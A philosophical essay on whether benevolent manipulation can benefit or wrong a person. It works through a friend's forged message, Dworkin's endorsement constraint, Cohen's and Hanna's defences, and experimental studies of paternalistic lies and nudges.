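Mara can succeed if her goal is to play a Bach suite well, but not if it is to be there for friends who want her back, because they never asked. Penner notes that, for Raz, choosing to pursue something is only really a choice if the pursuit is genuine. Mara's pursuit is genuine enough, but Ilan made up part of what she is pursuing.

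Raz holds that living well in a society like ours requires choosing for oneself. This is a strong reason to doubt that Mara would live well if Ilan ran her whole life by tricks. It is a weaker reason to doubt that she gains from one forged message, because a life can be autonomous overall even if it includes one evening of manipulation.

### Does she have to endorse it?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further and made a person's own approval a condition of benefit. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) describes two views he contrasted. On the additive view, the good things in a life have value whether or not the person endorses them, and endorsing them adds more. On the constitutive view, which Dworkin favored, something the person doesn't endorse can contribute to the value of their life only as a means to something else.

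Dworkin held that if a misanthrope thinks other people's love is worthless, their love does not make his life any better for him. On an objective list theory, by contrast, a misanthrope with no friends has a worse life for lacking them even if he has no regrets, as *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom* points out.

Philosophers call Dworkin's requirement the endorsement constraint. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka used it to argue that governments defeat their own purpose when they bypass people's beliefs about value to try to improve their lives.

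If Mara is content with her videos and sees no value in having music in her life, the endorsement constraint implies that Ilan can't improve her life by getting her to play. But if she has been saying for months that she wants to play, she already endorses playing, so the constraint is met however Ilan gets her to do it. The constraint is about what a person values, whereas the original argument was about why she acts, and people often have bad reasons for doing things they value.

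The constraint is also hard to believe in its strict form. *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* (Sládeček 2021) discusses an objection by Thomas Hurka, who thinks governments may promote good lives. Hurka distinguishes a strong version, on which an activity that someone doesn't endorse has no value, from a weak version, on which it only has less value than it could. He finds the strong version absurd. Sládeček mentions Kafka, who was unhappy with writing that others regard as extraordinary, but this is not a very good counterexample, since a book can be great without having done its author any good.

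Richard Arneson has a better example. Samantha writes an excellent poem but denies that this adds anything to her life, because she has unthinkingly accepted a silly theory of art. Arneson thinks the poem makes her life better anyway. He argues that if we compare two otherwise identical lives, most of us would judge the one with the poem to be better for the person living it. In his second version, Samantha also loves someone who loves her back, but as a Stoic she neither endorses nor wants the relationship. That is harder to imagine, because loving someone deeply already seems to involve some approval.

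Arneson also explains why the constraint is attractive. People usually get more out of things they value, and he thinks philosophers have mistaken this psychological fact for a truth about what well-being is.

T. M. Wilkinson rejected Dworkin's constraint in 2003 on three grounds. He argued that when people are badly wrong about something important in their lives, Dworkin must either accept a conclusion that is hard to believe or weaken the constraint until it no longer blocks all the paternalism he opposed. The constraint implies, for instance, that a woman's friendships do nothing for her if she has picked up a foolish theory about friendship. Dworkin could exempt mistakes like hers, but then a paternalist could often say that the person he is helping has made such a mistake.

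Wilkinson also argued that the constraint can't be sensibly applied when people change their minds. Mara might love playing at twenty, think at forty that those years were a waste, and be glad of them again at sixty. It would be strange if the same years had been good for her, then worthless, then good again. But if only her opinion at twenty counts, her later and perhaps wiser judgments make no difference.

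Wilkinson's remaining target was Dworkin's main argument for the constraint, which appeals to integrity, or living by one's own convictions. Wilkinson thought that the value of integrity does not support Dworkin's opposition to paternalism. He may be right, because someone's convictions can change, and a life that fits the convictions she ends up with may have as much integrity as the life she would otherwise have led.

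*Conditional Objectivism*, the compromise proposed in the 2026 article, holds that something on the list of objective goods benefits a person unless she would rationally reject it after reflection. Samantha would presumably give up her silly theory of art on reflection, so her poem counts as a benefit to her. If Mara gave up music because she had thought hard about what it did to her, playing again might not benefit her. But it is hard to find out what she would reject, and Ilan is likely to assume that any objection she has to the cello would disappear if she thought about it properly.

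If the weak version is right, manipulation can deliver some of the good but usually not all of it. Suppose an evening of playing is worth ten to Mara if she endorses it and six if she doesn't, while an evening of videos is worth two however much she likes them. If Ilan tricks her into playing without changing her mind about music, she is four points better off than if she had watched videos, but four points worse off than if he had persuaded her. Nobody can measure these values so precisely, but the example shows why it is often too strong to call manipulation self-defeating.

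### Learning to love what one was tricked into

The argument also takes too little account of how motives can change over time. Mara may start playing because of the message but, a month later, play because she loves the slow movement she is working on, which is the right reason.

Hurka describes a professional philosopher who strongly wants to watch television although he knows that reading philosophy would be better. His wife forces or tricks him into reading. Hurka thinks that habit can then supply the right motive, or strengthen one that was too weak to prevail. Sládeček objects that a spouse may do this but a government may not, because a state loses its legitimacy if it deceives its citizens. This objection concerns who may do the tricking and doesn't dispute Hurka's claim that the philosopher benefits.

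Teachers often rely on something similar. Vance Kasten, writing about manipulation and teaching in 1980, described manipulation as misleading someone so that what she does differs in kind from what she meant to do. A lesson in Rousseau's *Emile*, which Inon discusses, fits this description because Emile means to go for a walk and ends up taking a lesson. He has asked his tutor what astronomy is good for. The next morning the tutor suggests a walk before lunch and arranges for them to get lost. Emile, hot and hungry, bursts into tears, although the town is just behind some trees. With the tutor's help, he then works out which way to go from the direction of the shadows at noon.

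The tutor deceived Emile about being lost, but he gave him a real reason to learn astronomy. It does help people find their way, though that is not the only reason to study it, or the best. Emile will still know how to find his way by the shadows even if he learns at twenty that the tutor knew the way home all along. So manipulators do not always supply the wrong reasons, and the second premise of the argument is false as a general claim.

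Other teaching tricks are less successful in this respect. Inon admits that he sometimes acted as if an exam mattered much more than he thought it did. A student who studies for that reason has learned something false about why the subject matters, and may drop it once the exam is over. Inon proposes judging such tactics by how they affect both people's understanding of their situation, as well as by their consequences and any breach of trust.

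Requiring people to begin with the right reasons would be too strict, because then hardly anyone could learn to care about anything new. In her chapter *Proleptic Reasons*, the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people who set out to appreciate classical music before they can hear what is good about it. They cannot yet act on the full value of the music, so they act on what Callard calls a proleptic reason, meaning that they know their appreciation is defective and feel the need to improve it.

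A listener of this kind knows that her reasons are imperfect, whereas Mara has no idea that anything is wrong with hers. Callard, in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, also distinguishes a change in values that a person makes herself from one that someone else makes in her. She calls the first aspiration, and separates it from self-cultivation, in which people acquire skills or habits that serve values they already have.

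If Mara wants to play but keeps picking up her phone, she needs self-cultivation at most. She already has the values, so the trick can work without changing them. If she is content with her videos, she is harder for Ilan to help. She isn't an aspirant, because she doesn't feel that she is missing anything. If a forged message makes her care about music, the change is, at least at first, something Ilan did to her. It could become her own work later, for example if she notices that she can hear more in a piece than she can play and starts practicing to close the gap. But Ilan can only hope for that, since he can't do it for her.

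### When is gratitude evidence of a benefit?

Mara may eventually tell Ilan that she has never been happier. He will naturally take this as proof that he was right, but her saying so could also be a result of what he did to her, just as people often grow used to whatever they have.

Arneson points out that coercion may push someone into a way of life that she comes to affirm as best for her, when she would otherwise have drifted from one goal to another without really endorsing any. This is a fair objection to the view that interference always leaves people alienated from their lives. Sládeček replies that she might have had good reason to value the drifting while it lasted, for example before she had a family. Her later contentment does not prove that her earlier life was worse.

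Dworkin accepted that paternalism can benefit a person who comes to endorse it, but not if the means used to win her over weakened her ability to reflect on the change. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) calls his limits on later endorsement arbitrary. It argues more generally that he overlooked how often people hold convictions without much reflection and how much the law helps shape those convictions. Discounting every conviction people acquired unreflectively would mean discounting most of what they learned from their parents.

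Dworkin's limit makes more sense as a rule about evidence. A belief that Mara absorbed as a child may be true, but her holding it is little reason to think so. Similarly, her approval of the cello is weak evidence if Ilan's methods would have made her approve of anything he chose. This is a worse problem than the one raised by Sunstein's Mary, who would have been content with either health plan, because Ilan may also have damaged the judgment we are relying on.

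Asking what Mara would think after calm and informed reflection does not always show whether she has benefited. Arneson came to doubt this test when he considered people whom injustice had damaged so badly that they would still endorse their narrow lives under ideal conditions for reflection. Ilan has not damaged Mara in this way, but a manipulator who worked on someone for years might, and that person's sincere thanks would then be poor evidence that the manipulator had done them good.

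Mara's gratitude is stronger evidence because she has tried both music and videos and can compare them. It is stronger still if she is discriminating, liking the Bach but complaining about the scales, since a person who is merely pleased with her lot tends to be pleased with all of it. The most useful test is whether she still wants to play after learning about the forgery. If she does, her reasons for playing no longer include the false one. If she stops playing the cello, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because she might stop out of anger at Ilan and start again by the spring.

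Even good evidence of this kind comes too late to guide Ilan, who has to decide, before he knows how she will feel, whether to forge the message.

### Amélie's good deeds

In Jean-Pierre Jeunet's film *Amélie* (2001), a waitress in Paris secretly tries to make other people happy through a series of benevolent manipulations. Some of her schemes could work much better than others.

Amélie's widowed father never goes anywhere. She steals his garden gnome and has a flight attendant send him photographs of it in front of famous sights, until he packs a suitcase himself. His reason for setting out is rather silly, but the places he visits will be real, and he can enjoy them for what they are. He is in the same position as the Mara who comes to love the slow movement.

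Amélie also gets a café regular and the woman at the tobacco counter interested in each other by hinting to each that the other is keen. The hints are false at first, but they become true for a while. The affair ends because the man is possessive, as he was before she interfered. So a trick can start a romance with some real affection in it, but it can't make the two people suited to each other.

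The concierge of Amélie's building is a different case. She has been grieving for decades over her husband, who left her for another woman and died abroad. Amélie steals his old love letters and pastes together a new one in which he begs forgiveness and promises to come home. She has it delivered as if the post had lost it for years, and the concierge is overjoyed to receive it.

If all that matters is how the concierge feels, Amélie has done her a great kindness. But the concierge wanted her husband to have loved her, and no letter of Amélie's could bring that about. Her endorsement doesn't help either, because Dworkin's view makes endorsement necessary for a benefit, not sufficient, and what she endorses may never have existed. She could fairly complain that the man she now mourns is partly Amélie's invention. Ilan's forgery is like the gnome as far as the cello is concerned, but if Mara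 most missed being wanted by her friends, it is much more like the letter.

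## When does the value of the end justify the manipulation?

If the forged message does Mara real good but also wrongs her, whether Ilan may send it depends on how much the good counts against the wrong. Most philosophers think a good enough end can sometimes justify manipulation, but they disagree about how, and a few deny that manipulation needs justification.

### Wrongs that a good end can outweigh or cancel

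Hardly any philosopher holds that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and an interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. Condemning the interrogator seems about as unappealing as Kant's notorious position that lying is always wrong. But the example doesn't help Ilan much, because the interrogator is saving other people and the terrorist had no right to keep her secret. One could accept the interrogator's manipulation and still hold that nobody may manipulate an innocent person for her own good.

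If an interrogator's trick to stop a bomb plot is still pro tanto wrong, he should use an honest appeal instead if one would work as well. But if the trick is only prima facie wrong and the plot cancels that wrongness, he has no moral reason to prefer the honest appeal.

In 2014, Marcia Baron combined the view that the presumption against manipulation can be defeated with the view that the wrong of manipulation can be outweighed. The presumption plausibly doesn't apply when a play works on the audience's emotions or a footballer tricks a defender into going the wrong way. Where it does apply, the manipulator needs a reason strong enough to outweigh the wrong, such as preventing a great harm that nobody can prevent by less wrongful means.

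In *Manipulation in Work and Play*, Parmer (2024) discusses examples in which Sophie Gibert thinks manipulation is not wrong in any respect. A basketball player taunts an opponent into making risky plays, and a negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity. Gibert points out that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology. Parmer replies that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, although locking people up is normally wrong, and suggests that the hostage taker has forfeited his claim against such treatment. Parmer doubts that the taunts are as innocent as Gibert assumes, but thinks that if they were, the conventions of competition would explain why.

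Neither explanation fits benevolent manipulation very well. Mara has done nothing to forfeit a claim against Ilan, and they are not competing. Her permission could cancel the presumption, and perhaps an understanding between them about tricks could too. Without either, Ilan's manipulation is justified only if the benefit outweighs the wrong, and even then he had a reason to look for another way to achieve it.

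### Cohen's defense of manipulation

Cohen (2025) goes further than Baron. He argues in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* that manipulation is often bad but not inherently so, which means there is no general presumption against it for a valuable end to cancel.

Cohen's concept of manipulation is broad. He describes an ordinary morning in which a parent sets the alarm clock ten minutes fast, tries to coax a small daughter out of her pajamas by saying that dressing quickly would show she is a grown-up, and texts a touchy colleague a slightly dramatic excuse for being late. Cohen identifies manipulation by a cluster of features rather than any single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these features, which include getting into a person's head, exploiting her psychological vulnerabilities, hiding what one is doing, having effects she doesn't want and departing from what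 people would expect in the situation. An act can have many of these features or few, so Ilan's jokes before the rehearsal and his forged message can both count as manipulation and still differ greatly.

Cohen first argues that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong, because no feature that would make it wrong is present in every case. He considers deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy. The jokes, for instance, deceive nobody. But every act of manipulation could still be wrong for one reason or another, just as every dish on a menu could be unhealthy, some because of the salt and others because of the sugar. Cohen therefore needs at least one clear case that is wrong for none of these reasons, and the jokes are a good candidate. His critics can answer that the jokes aren't manipulation, but then part of the disagreement is only about what the word means.

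Disrespect is the hardest of these features to rule out, because Cohen builds the metaphor of operating a machine into the concept of manipulation. But in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, Cohen (2025) argues that this "mechanification" need not involve the disrespect of treating someone as an object. He also rejects the neat contrast between respectful reasons and disrespectful power, since one can treat people as rational and use some soft power on them at the same time. A teacher does both when she saves her best argument for when the class is awake.

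Cohen also doesn't think that respect always requires treating people as rational. Friends who play tricks on each other are not exchanging arguments, but neither has to feel slighted. He adds that manipulation is often essential for politeness and privacy. A host who hears someone start to ask about a guest's divorce might knock over a glass to change the subject, and the guest would probably be grateful.

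Manipulation could be regrettable even when it wrongs nobody. Cohen replies that it does much good as a "social lubricant", helping people cooperate and overcome psychological barriers where argument would fail or make things worse. Telling a shy colleague that there is no reason to be shy, for example, rarely helps. In *On Manipulation in Politics*, Cohen (2025) extends the point to public life, where leaders have to mobilize people, negotiate and keep society stable. He thinks manipulation is sometimes necessary to overcome people's unwillingness to take in political information, so that rational persuasion can begin.

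But something can be indispensable and still bad in one respect. Surgeons do a lot of good by cutting people open, though we would rather they could use a pill. Cohen could reply that tact is different, because few of us would want to replace it with blunt statements even if those worked equally well. That seems true of the jokes and the spilled glass, but not of the forgery. Even Ilan would presumably have preferred that Mara's old friends write to her themselves, if they had been willing.

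Cohen's theory therefore supports Ilan less than he might hope. According to the encyclopedia, a morally neutral definition of manipulation still leaves us to explain why the wrongful cases are wrong. The forged message has most of the features of a clear case of wrongful manipulation, since Ilan hides what he is doing and exploits Mara's fondness for her friends. It is also a lie, and he still has to show that the benefit justified lying.

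### Hanna's defense of paternalism

Jason Hanna argues that we may intervene in a person's life when doing so is best for her and wrongs nobody else (*In Our Best Interest*, 2018). In Mara's case, this seems to permit the forged message if nothing else Ilan could do would serve her interests equally well.

One argument that manipulation is justified whenever it benefits the manipulated person overall starts from the common view that rights have thresholds. You may not break someone's arm to spare a stranger a slightly worse injury, but perhaps you may do it to save a hundred lives. The threshold is high because it is unfair to harm one person for another's gain. This reason doesn't apply when the person harmed is also the one who gains, so one could then set the threshold at zero and count any net benefit to her as enough.

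A story that Sunstein takes from the philosopher John Rawls challenges this view. During World War II, a Lutheran pastor told troops in a sermon that God aimed their bullets at the Japanese and protected them from Japanese ones. Rawls rebuked him, although he supposed that the pastor was trying to comfort the men. Sunstein thinks Rawls was angry because the pastor had treated the troops with contempt. If the sermon comforted them and did no harm, Hanna's principle seems to allow it. Hanna could reply that soldiers take more risks when they think God is shielding them, but then Rawls would have needed evidence that the sermon led to more casualties to know whether his anger was justified.

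The threshold argument also fails to address Mara's complaint, which is that Ilan settled a question that was hers to settle. That is just as true even though she gained from it. The argument addresses the complaint that he sacrificed her for somebody else's benefit, which she doesn't need to make.

Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, defends a rival view that takes this complaint seriously. On this view, paternalism is presumptively wrong because the paternalist substitutes his own judgment for the other person's, but a large enough benefit can justify it. The size of the benefit required depends on how the act engages with the person's will. Suppose two friends want you to spend less. One insists that you not give her a birthday present, and the other disables the pop-up ads on your computer that feed your compulsive shopping. Cholbi thinks the friend who disables the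 ads interferes more seriously, even if you save the same amount either way.

Cholbi also holds that interfering with a person's choice of ends is generally worse than interfering with how she pursues them. So Ilan would need a larger benefit to justify manipulating Mara if she is content with her videos than if she has been trying to play and failing. Hanna can agree that people often know their own ends best, but in his view this affects only how likely Ilan is to be right.

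### Keeping Tonya from going back

The case for benevolent manipulation is about as strong as it can be when Irving tries to keep Tonya from going back to an abusive partner she had decided to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't specify his tactic, so suppose that he has run out of arguments and she has started to pack. He falsely tells her that her partner has been boasting to the neighbors about what will happen when she comes home, and she is frightened enough that she doesn't go back.

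Most people would probably say that Irving did the right thing. But suppose he could have asked Tonya's sister to stay with her for a week, and this would have kept her away just as surely. Then it seems that he should have called the sister. The positions differ more over the sister than over the lie:

| Position | May Irving tell the story if nothing else will keep Tonya away? | Should he call the sister if that would work as well? |
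|---|---|---|
| Manipulation is always wrong on balance | No | Yes |
| It is always pro tanto wrong | Yes, if the danger is great enough | Yes |
| It is prima facie wrong, and the danger cancels the presumption | Yes | Not because of the manipulation, though the lie may count separately |
| Baron's combination | Yes, if the danger is great enough | Yes, unless something cancels the presumption |
| Cohen: not inherently wrong | Probably | Yes, if the lie or the fright is wrong in itself |
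| Hanna: the person's best interests are enough | Yes, if staying away is best for her | Only if that is better for her |

A follower of Hanna can say that calling the sister is better for Tonya, since she gets company instead of a false fear and has no lie to discover later. To test whether this is the only reason to prefer the call, we can suppose that the sister is tiresome company and that Tonya would never learn the truth, making the two plans equally good for her. Anyone who still wants Irving to call the sister thinks that manipulating Tonya would count against him apart from its effect on her interests. According to the encyclopedia, it is plausible that an honest way would be morally better.

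That judgment is awkward for people who think manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy. Irving seems to be supporting Tonya's autonomy by helping her keep to a decision she made for herself, so they could deny that he has done anything wrong, even pro tanto. Or they could treat him like the teacher who manipulates a student into a useful class, whose brief interference brings lasting help. That would explain both why the lie was justified and why the sister would have been better. It won't satisfy anyone who thinks it wrong to reduce a person's autonomy now even to give her more later.

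### What Irving has that Ilan lacks

Irving's lie is easier to defend than Ilan's, and the differences suggest what is needed to justify manipulation. The most obvious difference is the size of the benefit, since Irving is protecting Tonya from violence while Ilan is improving Mara's evenings. If manipulation is wrong in any respect, a small benefit will rarely outweigh that wrong.

The benefit of manipulating someone should also be measured against the best honest alternative, not against doing nothing. If a frank talk would get Mara playing three evenings a week and Ilan's forgery would get her playing five, the forgery's benefit is only the two extra evenings.

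Manipulation is also justified only if no less objectionable means would work. A forgery is therefore unjustified if honest advice or a milder trick would be enough. For example, Ilan could leave the cello by her chair, and Irving could dwell on something frightening that the partner really did. Neither has to try every alternative first if waiting is dangerous, but Ilan has all winter to try them, while Irving has perhaps an hour before Tonya finishes packing.

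Finally, Tonya's own commitments support Irving's aim, because she had already decided to leave. Her commitment only makes the wrong of lying to her smaller, since she can be determined to stay away and still object to her friends' frightening her. Her prior consent could cancel the wrong. If she had asked Irving, on the day she left, to stop her from going back by any means he could think of, she would have authorized the lie as well as the end.

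Greenspan considers a stricter condition: manipulation is justified only when the person would endorse the process as well as the end. She adds that it may be enough if the person can laugh it off. Mara might laugh off a false invitation to a rehearsal that turned out to be a surprise party, but probably not a false message about how much her friends missed her. The condition seems too strict when the danger is extreme. If Tonya would never forgive the lie but her partner might well have killed her, Irving could reasonably accept her anger in order to keep her alive.

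The person's support is therefore better understood as lowering the benefit needed to justify manipulation than as a strict requirement. Many people would excuse a lie that got Tonya out of mortal danger even if she had never meant to leave. They would be much less ready to excuse Ilan if Mara is contented, because he can't appeal to a great danger or to any decision she has made.

Sunstein describes a harder case from his own family. Doctors found that his father had an untreatable brain tumor and about a year to live. His mother told his father that the tests had found nothing serious, and she told her son to keep the secret. Sunstein writes that he doesn't know whether she was wrong. The benefit may have been large, since she spared her husband the fear for as long as the lie lasted, and no honest conversation could have done that. But unless he had told her what he would want, she was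 guessing, since some people would rather not know and others would want to know so they could spend their last year differently.

### Manipulation to offset manipulation

Irving might add that someone else manipulated Tonya first. Suppose her partner has been sending her messages that play on her guilt and make her doubt her own memory of the abuse. T. M. Wilkinson discusses such situations in *Counter-Manipulation and Health Promotion* (2017). In his example, a health campaign plays on men's fears of impotence to counter advertisements that make smoking seem sexy.

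Counter-manipulation is appealing because a person already under someone else's influence has less independence to lose. A push in the opposite direction might even bring her closer to the choice she would make if everyone left her alone. This works best when the second influence offsets the first. If the partner has made Tonya feel far too guilty, and Irving plays the guilt down a little more than the facts warrant, she may end up feeling about as guilty as she should. But his invented story leaves her guilt unchanged and adds a false fear, so she makes the right choice with two distortions in her thinking rather than one.

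Irving's counter-manipulation differs from self-defense because he lies to Tonya, who has already been the victim once, whereas people who defend themselves use force on the attacker. The comparison with self-defense would fit much better if he lied to the partner about where she was staying.

Counter-manipulators also have to ask whether something less objectionable would work. Irving could answer Tonya's doubts about her memory directly by showing her what she wrote about the partner in the week she left. A health agency could explain to smokers how the advertisements work on them, though this might persuade fewer people than frightening them would. Ilan might say that the designers of Mara's video app manipulated her first, by removing every natural place to stop. He could offset that fairly precisely by showing her how to turn off automatic playback, whereas a forged message from a quartet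 is unrelated to how the app manipulated her.

### What the manipulator doesn't know

A manipulator can meet all these conditions as he sees them and still be wrong about what is good for the person, because outsiders often lack critical information about her life. This was Sunstein's welfarist objection in *Evaluating Manipulation*. When discussing paternalistic coercion in his book, Sunstein also says that people who don't know what is best for them can still learn from their own errors. Irving is fairly safe from the welfarist objection, because he knew from Tonya's own decision what she thought was best. The objection is more serious for someone who manipulates many strangers.

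Imagine a health service that wants 1,000 patients to take up running. Eighty percent of them would gain 5 units of well-being each. The other 20 percent have bad knees and would lose 10 units each. The service cannot tell which patients have bad knees, but the patients themselves know.

If the service manipulates them, all 1,000 start running. The 800 who benefit gain 4,000 units and the 200 with bad knees lose 2,000, which leaves a net gain of 2,000. If it gives them reasons instead, it persuades only half of those who would benefit and none of those who wouldn't. Those 400 people gain 5 units each, which is also 2,000 in total. The manipulation therefore produces no extra benefit that could outweigh the wrong of manipulating people.

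The result changes with the share of patients for whom running is good:

| Share who would gain | Net gain from manipulation | Net gain from reasons | Extra gain from manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 500 | 1,750 | −1,250 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 90% | 3,500 | 2,250 | 1,250 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

At 90 percent, the service might claim a gain of 3,500, but giving people reasons alone would have produced 2,250 of that, leaving only 1,250 to weigh against the wrong of manipulating 1,000 people. Of those people, 450 would have started running after an honest explanation and 100 are worse off, so only the other 450 benefited because of the manipulation.

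These numbers are invented and rest on several assumptions. One is that one patient's gain can make up for another's loss, which many people would reject when the losers never agreed to the risk. Others are that all the winners gain equally, all the losers lose equally, patients who don't run neither gain nor lose, and persuasion takes no more effort than manipulation. Assuming that nobody with bad knees takes up running after hearing the reasons makes honesty look better, since some people misjudge their own knees. The figures also leave out any loss of trust if patients find out, and anything they would have learned by choosing for themselves, both of which would count against manipulation.

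The most important assumption is probably how often reasons persuade people. If they persuade only a quarter of those who would benefit, then at 80 percent the honest approach yields 1,000 and manipulation yields 1,000 more. The knowledge argument is therefore weaker when people are very hard to persuade, as some smokers are.

The case against manipulation is also weaker when the manipulator can find out whom he would harm. If the service knew whose knees were bad, it could leave those 200 patients alone and manipulate the other 800, for a gain of 4,000, twice what giving reasons would achieve. But the easiest way to find out is to ask the patients, and the service could give them reasons to run in the same conversation.

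## Does telling people that they are being steered remove the objection?

A health service that wants its patients to run could steer them openly. It might enroll them all in a running group and tell them that it did so because people seldom cancel, that it wants them to be fitter, and that they are free to drop out. Many defenders of nudges think this openness answers most of the objection. Some think it is enough that the service *could* explain itself, even if it never does.

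People who appeal to openness may mean that an influence would still work if the person knew about it, that she would not object if she knew, or that someone has told her. An influence can meet one of these conditions and fail another. If Ilan plans to surprise Mara with her old quartet at dinner, telling her would spoil the plan, but she probably wouldn't object to it. If he threatens to get her fired, he has told her exactly what he is doing, and the threat works because she knows, but she objects strongly.

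### What the manipulator would have to say

The political theorists Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea worked out a detailed version of the proposal in 2024. On their account, influence avoids being manipulative only if it meets two conditions:

1. **Suitable reasons.** The influencer offers reasons that he himself thinks support what he is saying. They need not settle the matter for him. Someone who never drinks can still recommend a local brewery's beer over a large company's.
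2. **Testimonial honesty.** He intends to give true and relevant information, and does not mean to hide anything that bears on his intentions.

Both conditions concern what the influencer believes, so he can meet them even with a bad argument. If Ilan urges Mara to get vaccinated because none of his vaccinated friends has fallen ill, his evidence is weak, but he is not manipulating her as long as he finds it convincing.

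Many nudges come with no stated reasons. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level usually does so without comment, and Dowding and Oprea hold that such unexplained arrangements generally fail the honesty condition. An explanation can fix this. Singapore, for example, writes to citizens and permanent residents over 21 to tell them that they are organ donors unless they opt out.

Where nobody has explained the nudge, Dowding and Oprea judge how manipulative it is by imagining the explanation:

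1. Write down what the influencer would say if he meant to be truthful and to include everything relevant.
2. Ask how embarrassed he would be to say it.
3. Ask whether the person, having heard it, would think he had manipulated her.

The cafeteria could admit without much embarrassment that people tend to take what is at eye level and that it wants them to eat well, whereas a supermarket would have to admit that it sells those shelves to the highest bidder. The result of this test is a matter of degree, and a nudge that passes easily is still mildly manipulative if nobody discloses it. It also matters who discloses it, since Ilan is no more honest if Mara works out for herself what he is doing.

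Applied to Ilan, the test gives roughly these results:

| What Ilan does | What he would have to say | Would it still work? | Would Mara object if she wants to play? | Would she object if she is content with her videos? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives reasons | "I think you'd be happier playing, and this is why" | Yes, if the reasons are good | No | Probably not |
| Invents the message | "I wrote it myself, and your friends never said it" | No | Very probably | Yes |
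| Inflates her guilt | "I'm exaggerating, because guilt gets you moving" | Hardly | Probably | Yes |
| Leaves the cello out | "I wanted you to see it before you saw your phone" | Probably | Probably not | Perhaps a little |
| Sulks | "I'll be bad company until you play" | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Threatens her | "Play, or I'll get you fired" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sulking and the threat both work openly, so an influence can still be effective and objectionable after it is disclosed. Stokke gives an example of a lie that is similarly open. Alan asks his boss, Burt, for a cigarette break. Burt thinks smoking is bad for Alan and answers that there is no time, though both know there is plenty. Burt deceives nobody, but he has still decided for Alan's own good that Alan won't smoke.

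Embarrassment is an unreliable guide with benevolent manipulators, because people who are sure they mean well are hard to embarrass. Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle, which bars a government from adopting any policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public, has a similar weakness. T. M. Wilkinson objected that some governments are comfortable defending very manipulative policies. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* likewise argues that a nudge can satisfy the principle and still be unacceptable. So the test depends mostly on how the person being steered would react, which Ilan has to guess.

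### How people judge those who lied for their benefit

Experiments on well-meant lies give some idea of how good such guesses are. *Paternalistic lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) reports seven studies with 2,260 participants. It separates lies that plainly benefit the person lied to from paternalistic lies, whose teller has to assume what is good for that person.

Five of the studies used a game. Participants received a message, supposedly from another player, about how a coin had landed. Their prize depended on whether they ended up with the right answer, and only the sender knew what the prizes were. Participants then learned whether the sender had lied and what the lie had got them. In the first study, which had 192 participants, some lies brought a second ticket for the same lottery. Others merely replaced one gamble with another that people on average liked as much, such as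 a 25 percent chance of $2.25 instead of a 50 percent chance of $1. Participants rated the sender's moral character from 1 to 7:

| What the lie did | Average rating if the sender told the truth | Average rating if the sender lied |
|---|---|---|
| Brought a second ticket | 3.99 | 4.54 |
| Replaced one gamble with another | 4.94 | 3.62 |

The later studies also found the penalty for paternalistic lies. The credit for plainly helpful lies is less certain, because it narrowly missed statistical significance in this study and was even smaller in a study with 534 people.

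To test whether people resent a paternalistic lie only when the liar guesses their preference wrong, the researchers asked 223 people beforehand whether they would rather have $10 immediately or $30 in three months. Even people who got the option they preferred were less satisfied with it if it came through a lie. But they were slightly happier than people who were told the truth and got the option they didn't want, so the outcome mattered more than the honesty.

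Explaining one's good intentions did not help much either. In a study with 528 participants, some senders added the note "Just trying to get you the outcome I thought you'd want." Participants could take up to $10 from the sender. On average, they took $1.97 from liars and $1.23 from honest senders. The note made no detectable difference to these amounts, although it slightly improved people's opinion of the liar's character.

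In a pilot, which Lupoli also describes in his dissertation, *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (2018), 148 people played the sender. Most of the 44 who lied said they had chosen the message they thought best for the receiver. Yet people who received paternalistic lies tended to doubt that the liar had been trying to do what was best for them, and this doubt partly explained their low ratings. They also felt that the liar had violated their autonomy and misjudged what they wanted. A benevolent manipulator who imagines explaining himself with a clear conscience may therefore badly misjudge how the other person will take the explanation.

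People judged lies less harshly when the liar had good grounds for knowing what the other person wanted. Another study asked 388 people to imagine that a friend called Jill had recommended the salad at a restaurant, pretending it was her favorite when she really preferred the cheeseburger. In one version, the two had already discussed whether the person wanted to lose weight and avoid temptation. In the other, they never had. Across this and two similar stories, people rated the liar's character at 4.54 if the liar knew their wishes and 3.99 if not. In Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when it hurts*, Levine describes the general finding that people welcome deception if they agree that they are better off for it or have already told the liar that they want it, but would rather have the truth if there is any question about that.

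This supports the distinction between the Mara who keeps saying she wants to play and the Mara who is content. The contented Mara would probably take the forged message as badly as people took the paternalistic lies. But even the first Mara has told Ilan only that she wants to play, not that she wants him to make up her friends' feelings.

Being caught in a helpful lie can also have mixed effects on trust. Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial Lies*, argue that selfishness caused the damage to trust that earlier researchers attributed to deception. They found that people were more willing to entrust money to someone who had told them a helpful lie than to someone who had told them a harmful truth, but had less confidence in the liar's integrity. Mara might similarly still trust Ilan to care about her but stop believing his messages.

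These games involved strangers lying over a few dollars, so the studies may understate how people feel about important lies. Sissela Bok, whom Stokke quotes, wrote that people who discover an important lie see that it kept them from choosing for themselves with the best information available.

### How much nudges do, and whether disclosure weakens them

If Ilan told Mara about the forgery, it would no longer work. Nudges are a better test of disclosure because they don't have to involve a false belief and researchers have measured their effects many times.

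Nudges often have small effects. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected 126 randomized trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest government nudge units in the United States. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by studies too small to detect modest effects reliably.

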